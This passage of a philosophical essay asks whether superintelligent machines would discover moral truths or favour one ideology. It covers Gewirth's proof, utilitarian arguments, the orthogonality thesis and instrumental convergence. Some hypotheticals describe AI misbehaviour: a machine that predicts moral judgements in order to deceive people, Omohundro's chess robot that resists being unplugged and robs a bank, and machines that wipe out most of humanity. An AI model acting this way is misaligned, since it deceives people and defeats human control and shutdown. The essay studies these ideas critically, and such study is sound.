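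Realists can reply that Caligula is making a mistake even though his goals are consistent, because suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it. They may be right, but Caligula might still never discover his mistake. If a false morality can be perfectly coherent, thinking harder won't lead a mind to the moral truth from every starting point. The mind also needs a decent starting point, or some sensitivity to moral reasons, and someone has to explain how a machine would acquire either one.

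Some realists answer that reasoning can show a mind something new as well as make its existing beliefs consistent. For example, people who have never thought about Future Tuesday Indifference see at once that it is silly. But everyone who reacts this way already cared about their own future pain.

### Learning what to want

Petersen tries to derive ethics from coherence without relying on moral realism. A machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would need to know whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, simulated clips, or clips that will never hold any paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. Programmers can't answer every question like this in advance, so the machine has to learn its final goal.

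It looks impossible for a machine to learn its final goal, because it would need some standard by which to correct that goal, and the standard would then seem to have been its real final goal all along. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot change what an agent wants unless the agent already has some other goal.

Petersen responds that people do seem to learn what they want. Scrooge, for example, comes to value good cheer over money, and we think he has improved, not merely changed. People gradually make their vague aims more specific by fitting them with their other aims and their beliefs about the world. Coherence among these aims and beliefs is definite enough to guide this process but too formal to be a goal itself.

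A machine that learned this way would need its plans to fit together over time, so it would have to cooperate with its later selves, which Hortense fails to do. But software can copy itself, split and merge, so there may be no fact about whether the program that finishes a job is the one that started it or a descendant. Petersen thinks such a machine would see itself as part of a chain of agents that share a goal, including the humans who designed it. To work out what its goal was, it would ask what they had wanted paperclips for and conclude that they wanted useful ones.

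One objection is that the machine's designer might have been a mad scientist taking revenge on an office-supply store. Petersen replies that her goals in turn grew out of other people's, with no sharp line between her aims and theirs. He concludes that the machine would end up looking for coherence among everybody's goals, which he thinks is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

The argument is least convincing when it extends from a machine's successors to its predecessors. A machine wants its successors to share its goal because that helps to achieve the goal. It has no similar reason to serve its predecessors. People know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, and they use contraception anyway. Petersen could answer that designers, unlike natural selection, have intentions, and that a mind unsure of its goal ought to consult whoever gave it one. That seems right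 for a machine that takes its goal to be whatever its designers meant, but designers who have built such a machine have already done most of what is needed to make it share their goals.

The lack of sharp lines doesn't help the argument much either, since people can tell day from night without a sharp line between them. A machine that found everyone's goals in conflict could make its own aims coherent far more easily by ignoring most other people's goals.

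Petersen concedes that if someone could specify a goal exactly, such as making paperclips of one alloy in one shape, the machine wouldn't have to learn it and "we would still be in serious trouble". Overall, he gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, which he calls hardly a triumph.

### Gewirth's proof

No superintelligence will ever square the circle with ruler and compass, however clever it is and whatever it wants. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, would like morality to bind machines in the same way. The proof Kornai has in mind comes from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, whose *Reason and Morality* (1978) argued that anyone who acts at all must accept, on pain of contradiction, that other agents have rights. Kornai outlines the derivation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains the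 reasoning behind it. In the agent's own voice, it goes like this:

1. I am doing something voluntarily, for a purpose.
2. I regard the purpose as good, if only in the sense that I think it worth achieving. (A burglar thinks this about burglary.)
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them. Freedom means control over my own behaviour, and well-being covers life, health and the other conditions of successful action. So these are necessary goods for me.
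4. I must therefore have them, and other people should not interfere with my having them. That amounts to claiming a right to them.
5. My ground for the claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so all agents have the right.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own. According to the encyclopedia's account, the argument, if it works, proves that every rational agent has to believe in these rights, not that the rights exist. This is an advantage here, because the argument would apply to a machine even if moral realism were false.

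Critics have attacked nearly every step, and the fourth looks the most vulnerable. A chess player may need her queen for everything she is planning, and think "I must keep it", without thinking that her opponent would do wrong to take it. Gewirth's defenders can reply that she could carry on without the queen, whereas no agent can be indifferent to losing the ability to act. But needing something, even desperately, is different from believing that others ought to respect that need. Perhaps the "should" in step 4 means only "should, as far as my purposes go". Step 5 would then show only that every agent makes such claims from its own point of view, and a machine could agree that we make ours without accepting that it must respect them.

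A superintelligence might also accept step 4 but say that its right comes from being an exceptionally intelligent agent, which we are not. Gewirth answers that being an agent was already enough to justify the claim, so the machine cannot add a further condition. This seems reasonable to anyone who has accepted the earlier steps.

Kornai wanted someone to turn the argument into a formal proof. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded it in Isabelle/HOL, a system in which a computer checks each inference, and they added a stronger variant the following year. According to *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Gewirth held that the move from "I" to all agents is purely logical and introduces no moral principle. A computer can help to settle that claim, but not whether needing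 something commits an agent to claiming a right to it. Whoever encodes the argument can assume that it does, and the computer will then verify the proof, but a machine that rejects the assumption hasn't contradicted itself.

Kornai sees two problems that would remain even if the proof were flawless. First, the principle protects agents, and a machine might not count us as agents. Few people have qualms about poisoning termites or fishing with earthworms, and the easiest way to deny human opponents their rights has been to declare them subhuman. Second, Kornai takes from Robert Nozick the point that a philosopher can offer only rational reasons for being rational. People contradict themselves all the time, and it doesn't hurt them much.

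Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, still prefer this approach to training machines on human values. They think such training may wear off as machines develop, while the machines' rationality can only increase. But they don't claim to know whether a machine's reasoning would govern its drives or the other way round. They propose to study this by experimenting with machines that can act only by proving theorems.

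Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, bases his hopes on cooperation instead of proof. He adopts the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition of morality as what restrains selfishness and makes cooperative social life possible. Waser argues that any mind with enough foresight would realise that ignoring others works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". This resembles Murphy's argument about trade and invites the same objection, that a superintelligence needn't fear the people it ignores.

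Waser answers that many diverse minds do better than a single immense one, so sociability will always win eventually. But he concedes that a badly designed machine could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He proposes giving it moral emotions that it cannot modify, because he thinks humans' moral sense, not their rationality, makes them behave well. If he is right about humans, we have reason to doubt that discovering moral truths would be enough to make a machine behave well.

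### Knowing and caring

Moral internalists expect a machine that knows what is right to have some motivation to do it. Externalists think it could judge an act to be right and have no motivation to do it. They point to people too depressed to care about duties they fully acknowledge, and to psychopaths who can say which acts are wrong but have no desire to avoid them.

Smith has a well-known argument for internalism. When good people change their minds about a moral question, their motives reliably change too. A voter who comes to think that the other party has the better moral case normally starts wanting to vote for it. Externalists have to explain this by a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith thinks good people care directly about things like their friends or justice, and that someone who cared only about rightness would be making a fetish of it. Externalists reply that there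 is nothing wrong with wanting to do the right thing, particularly for someone who isn't sure what it is. Developers could perhaps build that desire into a machine, but its good behaviour would then depend on their having done so, and not on its intelligence alone.

Internalism also supports the argument less strongly than it seems to. It implies only some motivation to act on one's moral judgments, and a slight reluctance to wipe out humanity could be outweighed by a strong desire for paperclips. Smith's version exempts agents who are practically irrational, so it is reassuring only about machines that are rational in a fairly demanding sense. A machine might be very good at getting what it wants without being rational in that sense.

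The argument has a further problem if internalism is true because of what "moral judgement" means. A machine could predict exactly what an ideal moral judge would say about any case, feel nothing, and use the predictions to deceive people. An internalist would say that this machine hadn't made any moral judgements. That may be correct, but it wouldn't make the deception any less harmful, and it only moves the difficulty from motivation back to discovery.

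Dung argues that moral knowledge gives a machine no instrumental reason to change its final goals. If its only final goal is G, and G doesn't include being moral, then abandoning G is usually a bad way to achieve G. Someone who wants their football team to win has good reason not to start wanting the other side to win, since they might then switch teams. Dung accepts that the machine could know which goals are morally adequate and could reconsider its own. Dung uses this argument to defend the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) proposes with some caveats in *The Superintelligent Will*.

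A realist like Parfit would object that not all reasons are instrumental. If suffering gives every agent a reason to prevent it, then a machine that ignores suffering is overlooking a reason, whatever its goal. But the machine might go on overlooking that reason, since it could be irrational by Parfit's standards and still be extremely good at achieving its goal.

*David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of an essay by the philosopher, traces the disagreement back to Hume and Kant. If Hume was right, values are independent of intelligence, and people have to build good ones into AI. If Kant was right, people will have less control over a superintelligence's values, but a more rational machine will have better ones. The design of AI doesn't settle which of them was right, though the behaviour of very capable machines might eventually provide evidence.

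### Whether the truths are utilitarian

The British philosopher David Pearce thinks that knowing suffering is bad can't be separated from caring about it. Nobody in agony needs an argument to show that it is bad, because its badness and the urge to make it stop are both part of what agony feels like.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), Pearce applies this to superintelligence. He argues that a mind that didn't understand how awful other people's agony is would be ignorant of something real, however good it was at mathematics. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched, give some idea of what fuller knowledge might be like. In his view, a genuine superintelligence would understand every point of view from the inside, so it would have no reason to favour one, and it would work to abolish suffering wherever it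 occurs.

If this argument works, it comes close to supplying all four premises. But vivid knowledge of someone's pain doesn't always produce kindness, since it may increase a sadist's enjoyment. Pearce can reply that the sadist doesn't feel the pain as his own. But a machine that did might feel it only long enough to learn from it, then switch the feeling off. Pearce also doubts that digital computers can be conscious, so on his own view the machines companies are building couldn't acquire the knowledge that would make them kind.

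The step from the badness of suffering to utilitarianism is large in any case. According to almost every moral theory, agony is bad. Utilitarians add that we should total up the good and bad across everyone and aim for the best total, but they disagree about how to do the sum. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who puts the relief of suffering ahead of the creation of happiness. Critics say this view implies that painlessly ending all life would be good, since nobody would suffer afterwards. A classical utilitarian would count the lost happiness and might prefer to fill the galaxy with people, so two utilitarian machines could have opposite goals.

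Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer start from a problem that the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick never solved, which was how to show that the egoist is wrong. Sidgwick thought that a rational person should aim at the good of everyone, but it seemed to him equally rational to aim at one's own good, since the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental" (quoted in Petersen).

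In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution debunks egoism but not universal benevolence, which breaks the tie between them. Natural selection would have given our ancestors a strong conviction that their own interests came first, followed by their children's, whether or not this was true, so the conviction is poor evidence for egoism. Selection can't easily explain why anyone believes in equal concern for distant strangers, because people who had such concern would on the whole have left fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that we reach this belief by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but it also lets us see some truths that were no use to our ancestors, including those of advanced mathematics.

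If this argument applies to machines, a superintelligence without our evolved biases should see the case for benevolence more clearly than we do. But evolution also gave us our sympathy, so a superintelligence without it might not be inclined towards morality at all.

Philosophers have doubted the argument even for humans. A belief can lack an evolutionary explanation and still be false, although de Lazari-Radek and Singer also require that it seem self-evident on careful reflection and that other careful thinkers agree. Guy Kahane has pressed the more serious objection that utilitarians need to know what is good for people as well as whose good counts, and the belief that pain is bad has about as obvious an evolutionary origin as any belief could have. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that we know pain is bad directly, by feeling it. But then their argument depends on something like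 Pearce's, and a machine that has never felt pain would have to rely on human testimony that it is bad.

Even if we have a duty of universal benevolence, a Kantian can deny that it overrides everything else. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues in this tradition that if certain reasons justify my action, I must accept that they would justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. An agent who breaks the principles that follow from this is reasoning incoherently, and those principles include respecting other agents' autonomy as well as promoting their welfare. On this account, a fully autonomous machine would be ethical simply because it acted for coherent reasons, and it would not be free to override one person's autonomy whenever doing so increased total welfare.

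Gewirth's principle is also about rights. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that it justifies a democratic and supportive state, with rights to economic democracy. Hoppe used a similar argument, which starts from arguing instead of acting, to defend self-ownership and private property. Both claimed that their opponents contradicted themselves, but a superintelligence could hardly agree with both.

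T. M. Scanlon gave another account, a contractualist one, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argued that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. His colleagues can rescue him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match watched by millions. Scanlon thinks they should, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering. He doesn't think the viewers' small pleasures add up to a reason for leaving Jones there, whereas a utilitarian would think they do if there are enough viewers.

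Utilitarians can answer that everyone accepts such sums in other settings. People build stadiums for the enjoyment of many spectators, knowing that construction may injure a few workers. Utilitarians can add that human intuitions are notoriously bad with large numbers, and that a superintelligence might help with this. Contractualists reply that imposing a small risk on workers who agree to it is different from leaving an identifiable man in agony. This dispute has gone on for decades, and the first three premises (realism, discovery and motivation) don't help settle it. A contractualist could use them unchanged to argue that a superintelligence would see that people are not containers for pleasure.

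Parfit's reply in *On What Matters* was more conciliatory. He argued that the best versions of Kantianism, contractualism and rule consequentialism, which judges rules by their results, all support the same principles. He compared their defenders to climbers approaching one mountain from different sides. If he was right, it matters less which of the three a superintelligence starts from. But under the combined theory, people should follow the best rules rather than maximise total wellbeing with every act, and many Kantians deny that their view leads to that theory.

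### The odds, and the prospect of correction

Some invented numbers illustrate how the argument's uncertainties compound. Suppose someone gives moral realism a probability of 0.5. If realism is true, they think there is a 0.8 chance that a superintelligence would discover the moral truths. If it did, they think there is a 0.4 chance that it would be motivated by them, and, given all of that, a 0.3 chance that the true morality is utilitarianism. The chance that a superintelligence becomes a utilitarian by this route is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.048, or about 5%. The chance that it is moved by moral truths of some kind is 0.16. Convincing this person that realism is certain would raise the 0.048 to 0.096, while convincing them that utilitarianism is the true morality would raise it to 0.16. With these numbers, a utilitarian who wants to persuade them should focus on arguing for utilitarianism.

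Each probability has to assume the earlier premises because the truth of one premise can make another less likely. For example, if internalism is true, nobody can grasp a moral truth and remain completely unmoved by it. A theory that requires people to give away most of their income then looks a little less likely to be true, because many people who seem to accept it are unmoved by it.

A realist who accepts the first three premises should also expect the machine to disagree with them about something. If moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, including the realist, a superintelligence would be the better judge of it. Physicists who hope a superintelligence will finish physics likewise expect it to revise the current textbook. Aristotle was an exceptionally able moral philosopher and defended slavery, so even able and sincere thinkers can make large moral errors.

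Modest doubts about individual beliefs are enough to make it likely that the machine would correct some of them. Take a utilitarian with ten controversial moral beliefs, each independent of the others and 90% likely to be true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. This person can reasonably expect the machine to confirm any given belief and still expect it to reject at least one of the ten. If they already had good reason to think it would reject a particular belief, they should lower their confidence in that belief now.

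An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, recommends handing control to philosophically reflective AIs because they are more likely to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to make horrendous moral errors. This is a reason to trust such AIs to investigate moral questions, but it would be a poor reason if people accepted only the answers they already held.

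However, the corrections might be very unwelcome. Kornai can well imagine machines deciding that, from their own moral standpoint, it is best to do away with all of humanity except one "Noah" family and start again. A consistent realist has to admit that such machines could have discovered a moral truth. They could also have learned the wrong goal, and people might have no way to tell which, since either kind of machine would presumably have excellent arguments.

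Utilitarians have had to correct their own views. For decades Singer held that what matters is satisfying preferences, and doubted that ethics was objective. By the time he and de Lazari-Radek published *The Point of View of the Universe* in 2014, he had changed his mind about both. The later Singer would therefore think that a superintelligence that shared all his 1980 views was wrong about what is good and about whether there are any moral truths.

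## The thesis that intelligence does not fix final goals

Every argument so far depends on some link between being intelligent and wanting the right things. Bostrom and Armstrong, colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that intelligence doesn't provide one, Bostrom in 2012 and Armstrong a year later in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong begins with famous scientists. J. Robert Oppenheimer and John von Neumann were both very intelligent, but Oppenheimer was on the left and von Neumann was on the right.

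The idea that intelligence does not fix final goals goes back to Hume's separation of beliefs from desires. Hume wrote in 1739 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Someone with that preference could be right about every consequence of destroying the world and still prefer it.

Bostrom applies this to machines, claiming that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. Some people also count good judgement about what is worth wanting as part of intelligence. They can call the thesis false, but they then have to show that a machine able to outwit everyone would also have that judgement.

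The thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate by themselves. Even if some beliefs can, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become enormously capable without acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom also considers a machine so alien that nothing inside it works like a belief or a desire, although it still steers the world towards some outcome.

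Both authors need the qualifier "more or less". Armstrong says the thesis is false if read literally, because a mind whose goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and no mind can use a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use. Few political goals fall into either group. Extreme opposition to technology may be an exception, since a superintelligence that held this view would have reason to switch itself off. Armstrong does allow impossible goals. If a planned economy can never work, a superintelligence could presumably discover that, but it could still have the final goal of getting as close to a working one as it can.

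### Reversing the goal

In the textbook picture, a rational agent has a model of the world and a utility function, U, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. For each action a, the model gives the probability P(o | a) of each outcome o. The agent calculates

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

and takes the action with the highest total. Armstrong observes that the thesis is trivially true of any machine with this design, because a programmer can replace U with another function. The most dramatic replacement is −U. The probabilities stay the same, and so does the procedure for searching through the actions, but every total changes sign. The agent now picks whatever it used to avoid most.

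Suppose, with invented numbers, that U is the percentage of a country's economy under state control. A collectivist machine uses U and an anti-statist machine uses −U. They share one model, which gives these predictions:

| Policy | Prediction | Expected state share |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalise more industries | 60% chance of a 50% share, 40% chance of a backlash that leaves it at 30% | 42% |
| Change nothing | The share stays at 40% | 40% |
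| Sell state companies | 70% chance of a 30% share, 30% chance that voters reverse the sale and leave it at 45% | 34.5% |

The collectivist machine nationalises and the anti-statist machine sells, although they agree on every figure. Suppose both become more intelligent and learn that the backlash is 70% likely. Nationalising would then give an expected share of only 36%, so the collectivist machine decides to change nothing. It has dropped a policy that many collectivists would defend, but it wants a large state as much as before.

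Human opponents usually want the same things in different proportions and seldom want exact opposites, so a much smaller change is enough. Suppose one policy raises average income by 10% and widens the gap between rich and poor by 6 points, while another raises income by 4% and narrows the gap by 3 points. An agent that scores each policy by its income gain, minus k for each point added to the gap, gives them 10 − 6k and 4 + 3k. It prefers the first policy if k is below two-thirds and the second if k is above it. The agent can learn the policies' effects from economics, but it can't learn the value of k that way.

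Reversing the goal doesn't reverse everything, because of instrumental convergence: both machines would want computing power and accurate opinion polls.

Neither machine is likely to change its goal by thinking about it because, as Dung argued, abandoning a goal is usually a bad way to achieve it. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and expects it of most agents, with exceptions. For instance, a machine might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others inspect it, so that partners would trust it.

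Häggström describes a more coercive exception in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A stronger machine that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser. It threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets, but offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser adopts its goal. The maximiser works out that accepting leads to more paperclips and rewrites itself. Machines could change their politics this way too, but they would end up with the politics of whoever could promise or threaten the most.

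People seem to change their values more easily than this. Bostrom suggests that they often don't know exactly what they value. A machine with equally vague goals might also change them, as Gillis expects and Petersen hopes.

### Whether such minds are possible, buildable or likely

The formula shows that equally able minds with opposed politics are possible. People might still be unable to build such minds, and the machines that companies train could turn out quite differently.

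It is harder to show that people could build them, because neural networks and human brains have no separate utility function to replace, as Armstrong concedes. His best argument involves an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would follow from a given action. Someone could connect it to a machine that is no more intelligent than a person and whose goal is a stateless society. That machine would ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and pick the one that brings a stateless society closest. Together they would act as a superintelligent anarchist. Connecting the same Oracle to a machine whose goal is monarchy would produce a superintelligent monarchist. So anyone who thinks that all superintelligences must share one politics has to say that nobody can build an Oracle, or that it would refuse to help machines with other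 political goals.

A superintelligence that understands why people ask questions might object to some of them and refuse to answer. But every superintelligence has to predict consequences for its own purposes, and it would be strange if nobody could ever give that ability to a machine with different goals.

Armstrong also argues that convergence would have to occur even when a designer was trying to prevent it. Suppose all superintelligences became social democrats. A wealthy libertarian who knew this could spend decades trying to build one that didn't, with the help of capable libertarian machines, and would have to fail every time, which is very hard to believe. Armstrong says this argument works less well against the weaker view that a superintelligence could not have certain kinds of goal. He also asks why people who expect designers to give AIs the wrong goals by mistake assume that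 these mistakes would all produce the same goals.

Neither author shows what ordinary training is likely to produce. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that readers move from the claim that an unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated. In a small poll that accompanied the essay, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship or an extremely weak one. When the author worded the question differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility alone.

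The essay lists several reasons why intelligence and final goals might be related in practice. Most developers want machines that people can live with, so they will aim to build them. Copying evolved brains might be the easiest way to build AI, and the copies would probably have motives like ours. Perhaps a machine can't model social life well without acquiring some sense of social responsibility. These reasons are uncertain, but they don't conflict with what Bostrom and Armstrong argued.

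The claim that any sufficiently intelligent mind would favour free markets covers all possible minds, so one possible counterexample refutes it. A narrower prediction, that the first superintelligence will favour free markets, could be true even if many other minds are possible. But whoever makes it has to explain what in the machine's training, rather than its intelligence, would lead it to that view, especially as researchers have already retrained language models to hold opposing politics.

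### What the thesis leaves open

Intelligence and good values could go together in practice even if the thesis is true. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite growing evidence that today's more capable AI systems tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to developers' deliberate and expensive safety training. A capable model that never had this training, or had it removed by fine-tuning, doesn't show the same agreement.

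Many people seem to expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. In two of Myers and Everett's nine studies, participants rated an AI comparable to current models and then read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. Those who read that it had become more intelligent then rated it as more moral too. This may partly explain why arguments from intelligence to good politics sound plausible.

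Factual beliefs could also converge. The collectivist and anti-statist machines agreed about everything anyone could measure or work out, and two superintelligences might agree far more than human economists do about the effects of rent control or the gold standard. If people's politics rests mainly on such factual claims, the thesis does little to weaken their argument that a superintelligence would agree with them.

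The thesis is not evidence against any ideology either. Socialism is not wrong just because some possible mind would reject it. Other possible minds would reject liberalism, or the view that torture is bad.

A middle position between "almost any goal" and "only one goal" is also possible. Häggström, who credits the idea to Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal moving through the space of possible goals as the machine reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere under the orthogonality thesis, but in only one place if every intelligent mind discovers and obeys one moral truth. It might instead have a handful of possible endpoints, each attracting machines that start nearby. A machine that began close to liberalism might then end up somewhere different from one that began close to socialism, and people would have to choose the starting point carefully.

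### Land and the will to think

The philosopher Nick Land thinks intelligence has a goal of its own, which is more intelligence. Bostrom treats self-improvement, self-preservation and gathering resources as means to almost any end, whereas Land thinks they are the only real ends. He argues that everything else creatures value for its own sake began as a means to survival and grew out of proportion. He expects a machine that cares only about improving itself to beat one that limits its self-improvement for the sake of paperclips or humans.

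Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often say that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Land asks about a different pill, which would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee, because only someone who had taken it could think those changes through. Refusing this pill means trusting one's present values more than better thinking. Land calls the willingness to take it the "Will-to-Think". He regards refusal as deliberate stupidity and expects those who choose it to lose.

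*Book review*, a discussion of Land's *Xenosystems* by a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judges that this argument defeats "not-especially-technical conceptions of orthogonality", which assume that intelligence should serve existing human values. That seems fair, but Bostrom's thesis is about what a mind can want, not what intelligence ought to serve.

A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips also doesn't have to choose between that goal and becoming more intelligent. While it has rivals, it can put everything into its own growth, just as Land's machine would, because a stronger machine can make more paperclips later. Its only disadvantage is the time and resources it spends checking that each improved version still has the same goal. That could decide a close race, so Land has a point about competition. But a machine with no serious rivals could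 spend its resources on whatever goal it had.

His point about origins is weaker. Parental love probably began as a means of passing on genes, but adoptive parents love their children anyway.

Even if Land is right, his view does not support the claim that a superintelligence would adopt any of these ideologies. A machine whose only final goal was its own growth would use markets, central planning or people for as long as they helped it grow.

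### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They think that warnings about superintelligence also rely on general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, and that a generally intelligent being can ask whether its end is worth pursuing. They compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

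Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such machines suppose that it could decide to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, yet they seem to think it could never conclude that some goals are better than others, or that it ought to keep a promise. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They see no reason why a machine that can think beyond the game to robbing a bank could not also think about its goals and obligations.

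Häggström answers that the machine could consider any of these thoughts, just as it could consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. Because it is intelligent, it would accept only the true ones. Whether killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the claim may well be false. If it means "against the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and still do it, since obeying the Ten Commandments was never one of its goals.

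"Bad" might also have an objective meaning that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then obey. Häggström doubts this combination, which he calls a tall order, but he admits that his case is a little circular. When a biologist asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't adopt a higher goal, he replied that a machine that did so had never really had paperclips as its final goal. This reply assumes that machines can have stable final goals, which is part of what the critics dispute.

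So Müller and Cannon are right that a very capable machine could examine its own politics, but they don't show that a libertarian machine and a socialist machine would reach the same conclusion by doing so.

### Values learned from text

Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), objects that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude. He argues that they learn from enormous quantities of human writing and pick up facts and values from the same sentences, so their answers "do not separate knowledge from values". A model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production will suggest machinery and materials. It won't suggest making paperclips out of people, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation.

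Heylighen also thinks a mind that kept knowledge and values separate couldn't cope with the world. A chess game with about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns can go in some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, and real life has no such limit. No computer could evaluate every possibility, so a mind needs values from the start to choose what to attend to.

This is a good correction to the formula, because a practical agent searches with learned hunches about what is promising, and hunches that suit U will suit −U badly. Reversing the goal therefore means retraining the hunches too, which people can do. For example, programmers have adapted strong chess engines to losing chess, a variant in which players win by getting rid of all their pieces. The collectivist and anti-statist machines would likewise notice different things in the same newspaper without either being more intelligent.

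Even if knowledge and values are tangled together in every language model, they can still differ from one model to the next. Heylighen grants that a model's values come mostly from the people who wrote its training texts, and that different prompts can bring out answers that seem to imply inconsistent values. A model can continue a Marxist pamphlet as a Marxist would and a lecture by Mises as Mises would, with the same knowledge of economics in both cases. Heylighen's argument gives a reason to expect language models to resemble the people they learned from, but those people disagree about politics, and we can't infer from the argument whose politics a more capable model would share.

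### A libertarian economist's concession

In March 2016, Caplan replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had listed four statements about AI and asked which of them Caplan would deny. The first was the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky took to include the claim that moral internalism is false. Caplan conceded that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest of this item too full of jargon to judge. He also agreed that a machine might kill people without hating them, because it had another use for their atoms.

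Caplan disagreed, "at least in spirit", with the claim that AI might become far more capable very quickly, and he rejected the conclusion that unfriendly AI was a critical problem. He argued that no species is automatically nice, including humans, so AI's not being automatically nice was "a flimsy reason to worry". Yudkowsky would need to show that AIs had a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, but only because governments would build such machines on purpose, and the machines scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist.

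In the comments, Yudkowsky pressed Caplan on why he wasn't worried. Did he think that a paperclip maximiser smarter than us wouldn't be dangerous, that no such machine would get much smarter than us, or that one was unlikely unless a government built it deliberately? Another commenter pointed out that the statement about atoms, which Caplan had accepted, seems to imply that people could easily build a dangerous machine by accident.

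Caplan reasonably asked for more than a bare possibility, but he had already granted more by accepting that governments can build un-nice machines on purpose. If they can, then intelligence doesn't remove the goals a machine's makers gave it. Caplan has spent much of his career defending free markets and presumably thinks that an intelligent enough mind could follow his arguments, but he did not suggest that a government's machine would follow them and change sides.

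### The step that fails

The orthogonality thesis blocks the last of the four steps from "this ideology is correct" to "the machine will act on it". A machine may well discover that markets produce more than planning does, or the reverse, and believe it as firmly as any partisan. But whether it acts on that belief depends on whether it has the partisan's goals.

If moral internalism is true, the argument may instead fail at the discovery step. As Bostrom points out, a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts fully.

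The thesis doesn't rule out a machine that acts on a true ideology. In an online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced people who assume that a smart AI would work out the right morality to give positive arguments for this. A realist who also defends internalism has begun to give such arguments, unlike someone who says only that the machine will be too intelligent to disagree.

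Murphy and Hayes largely avoid the problem, since their machines trade, or hold Bitcoin, to achieve goals they already have. Such arguments have to show that an ideology's institutions would be useful to a machine whatever its final goal.

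## Which parts of an ideology follow from facts or from any agent's needs

Superintelligences with very different final goals would still want many of the same means, such as energy and computing power, because these help with almost any goal. Those means might include institutions that some ideologies favour, such as private property or sound money. Better knowledge of the facts might also settle some political disputes.

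### What almost any agent wants

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, describes a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play if it is unplugged, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. More hardware would improve its play, so it will try to get more, and its goal gives it no reason to care who gets hurt. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) adds that the robot would want money for chess books and tutors, and might rob a bank to get it.

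Agents with very different final goals tend to want some of the same means, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. The five he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He notes exceptions to most of them. An agent with excellent advisers may not need to be intelligent itself, and one that arrives after its rivals have claimed everything may find no resources worth pursuing. Whether a technology is better also depends on whose goals it serves. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose them, because the looms made their skills worthless.

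Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of instrumental convergence to argue that AIs will seek power. Even if Bostrom is right about all five instrumental goals, none of them is a political doctrine.

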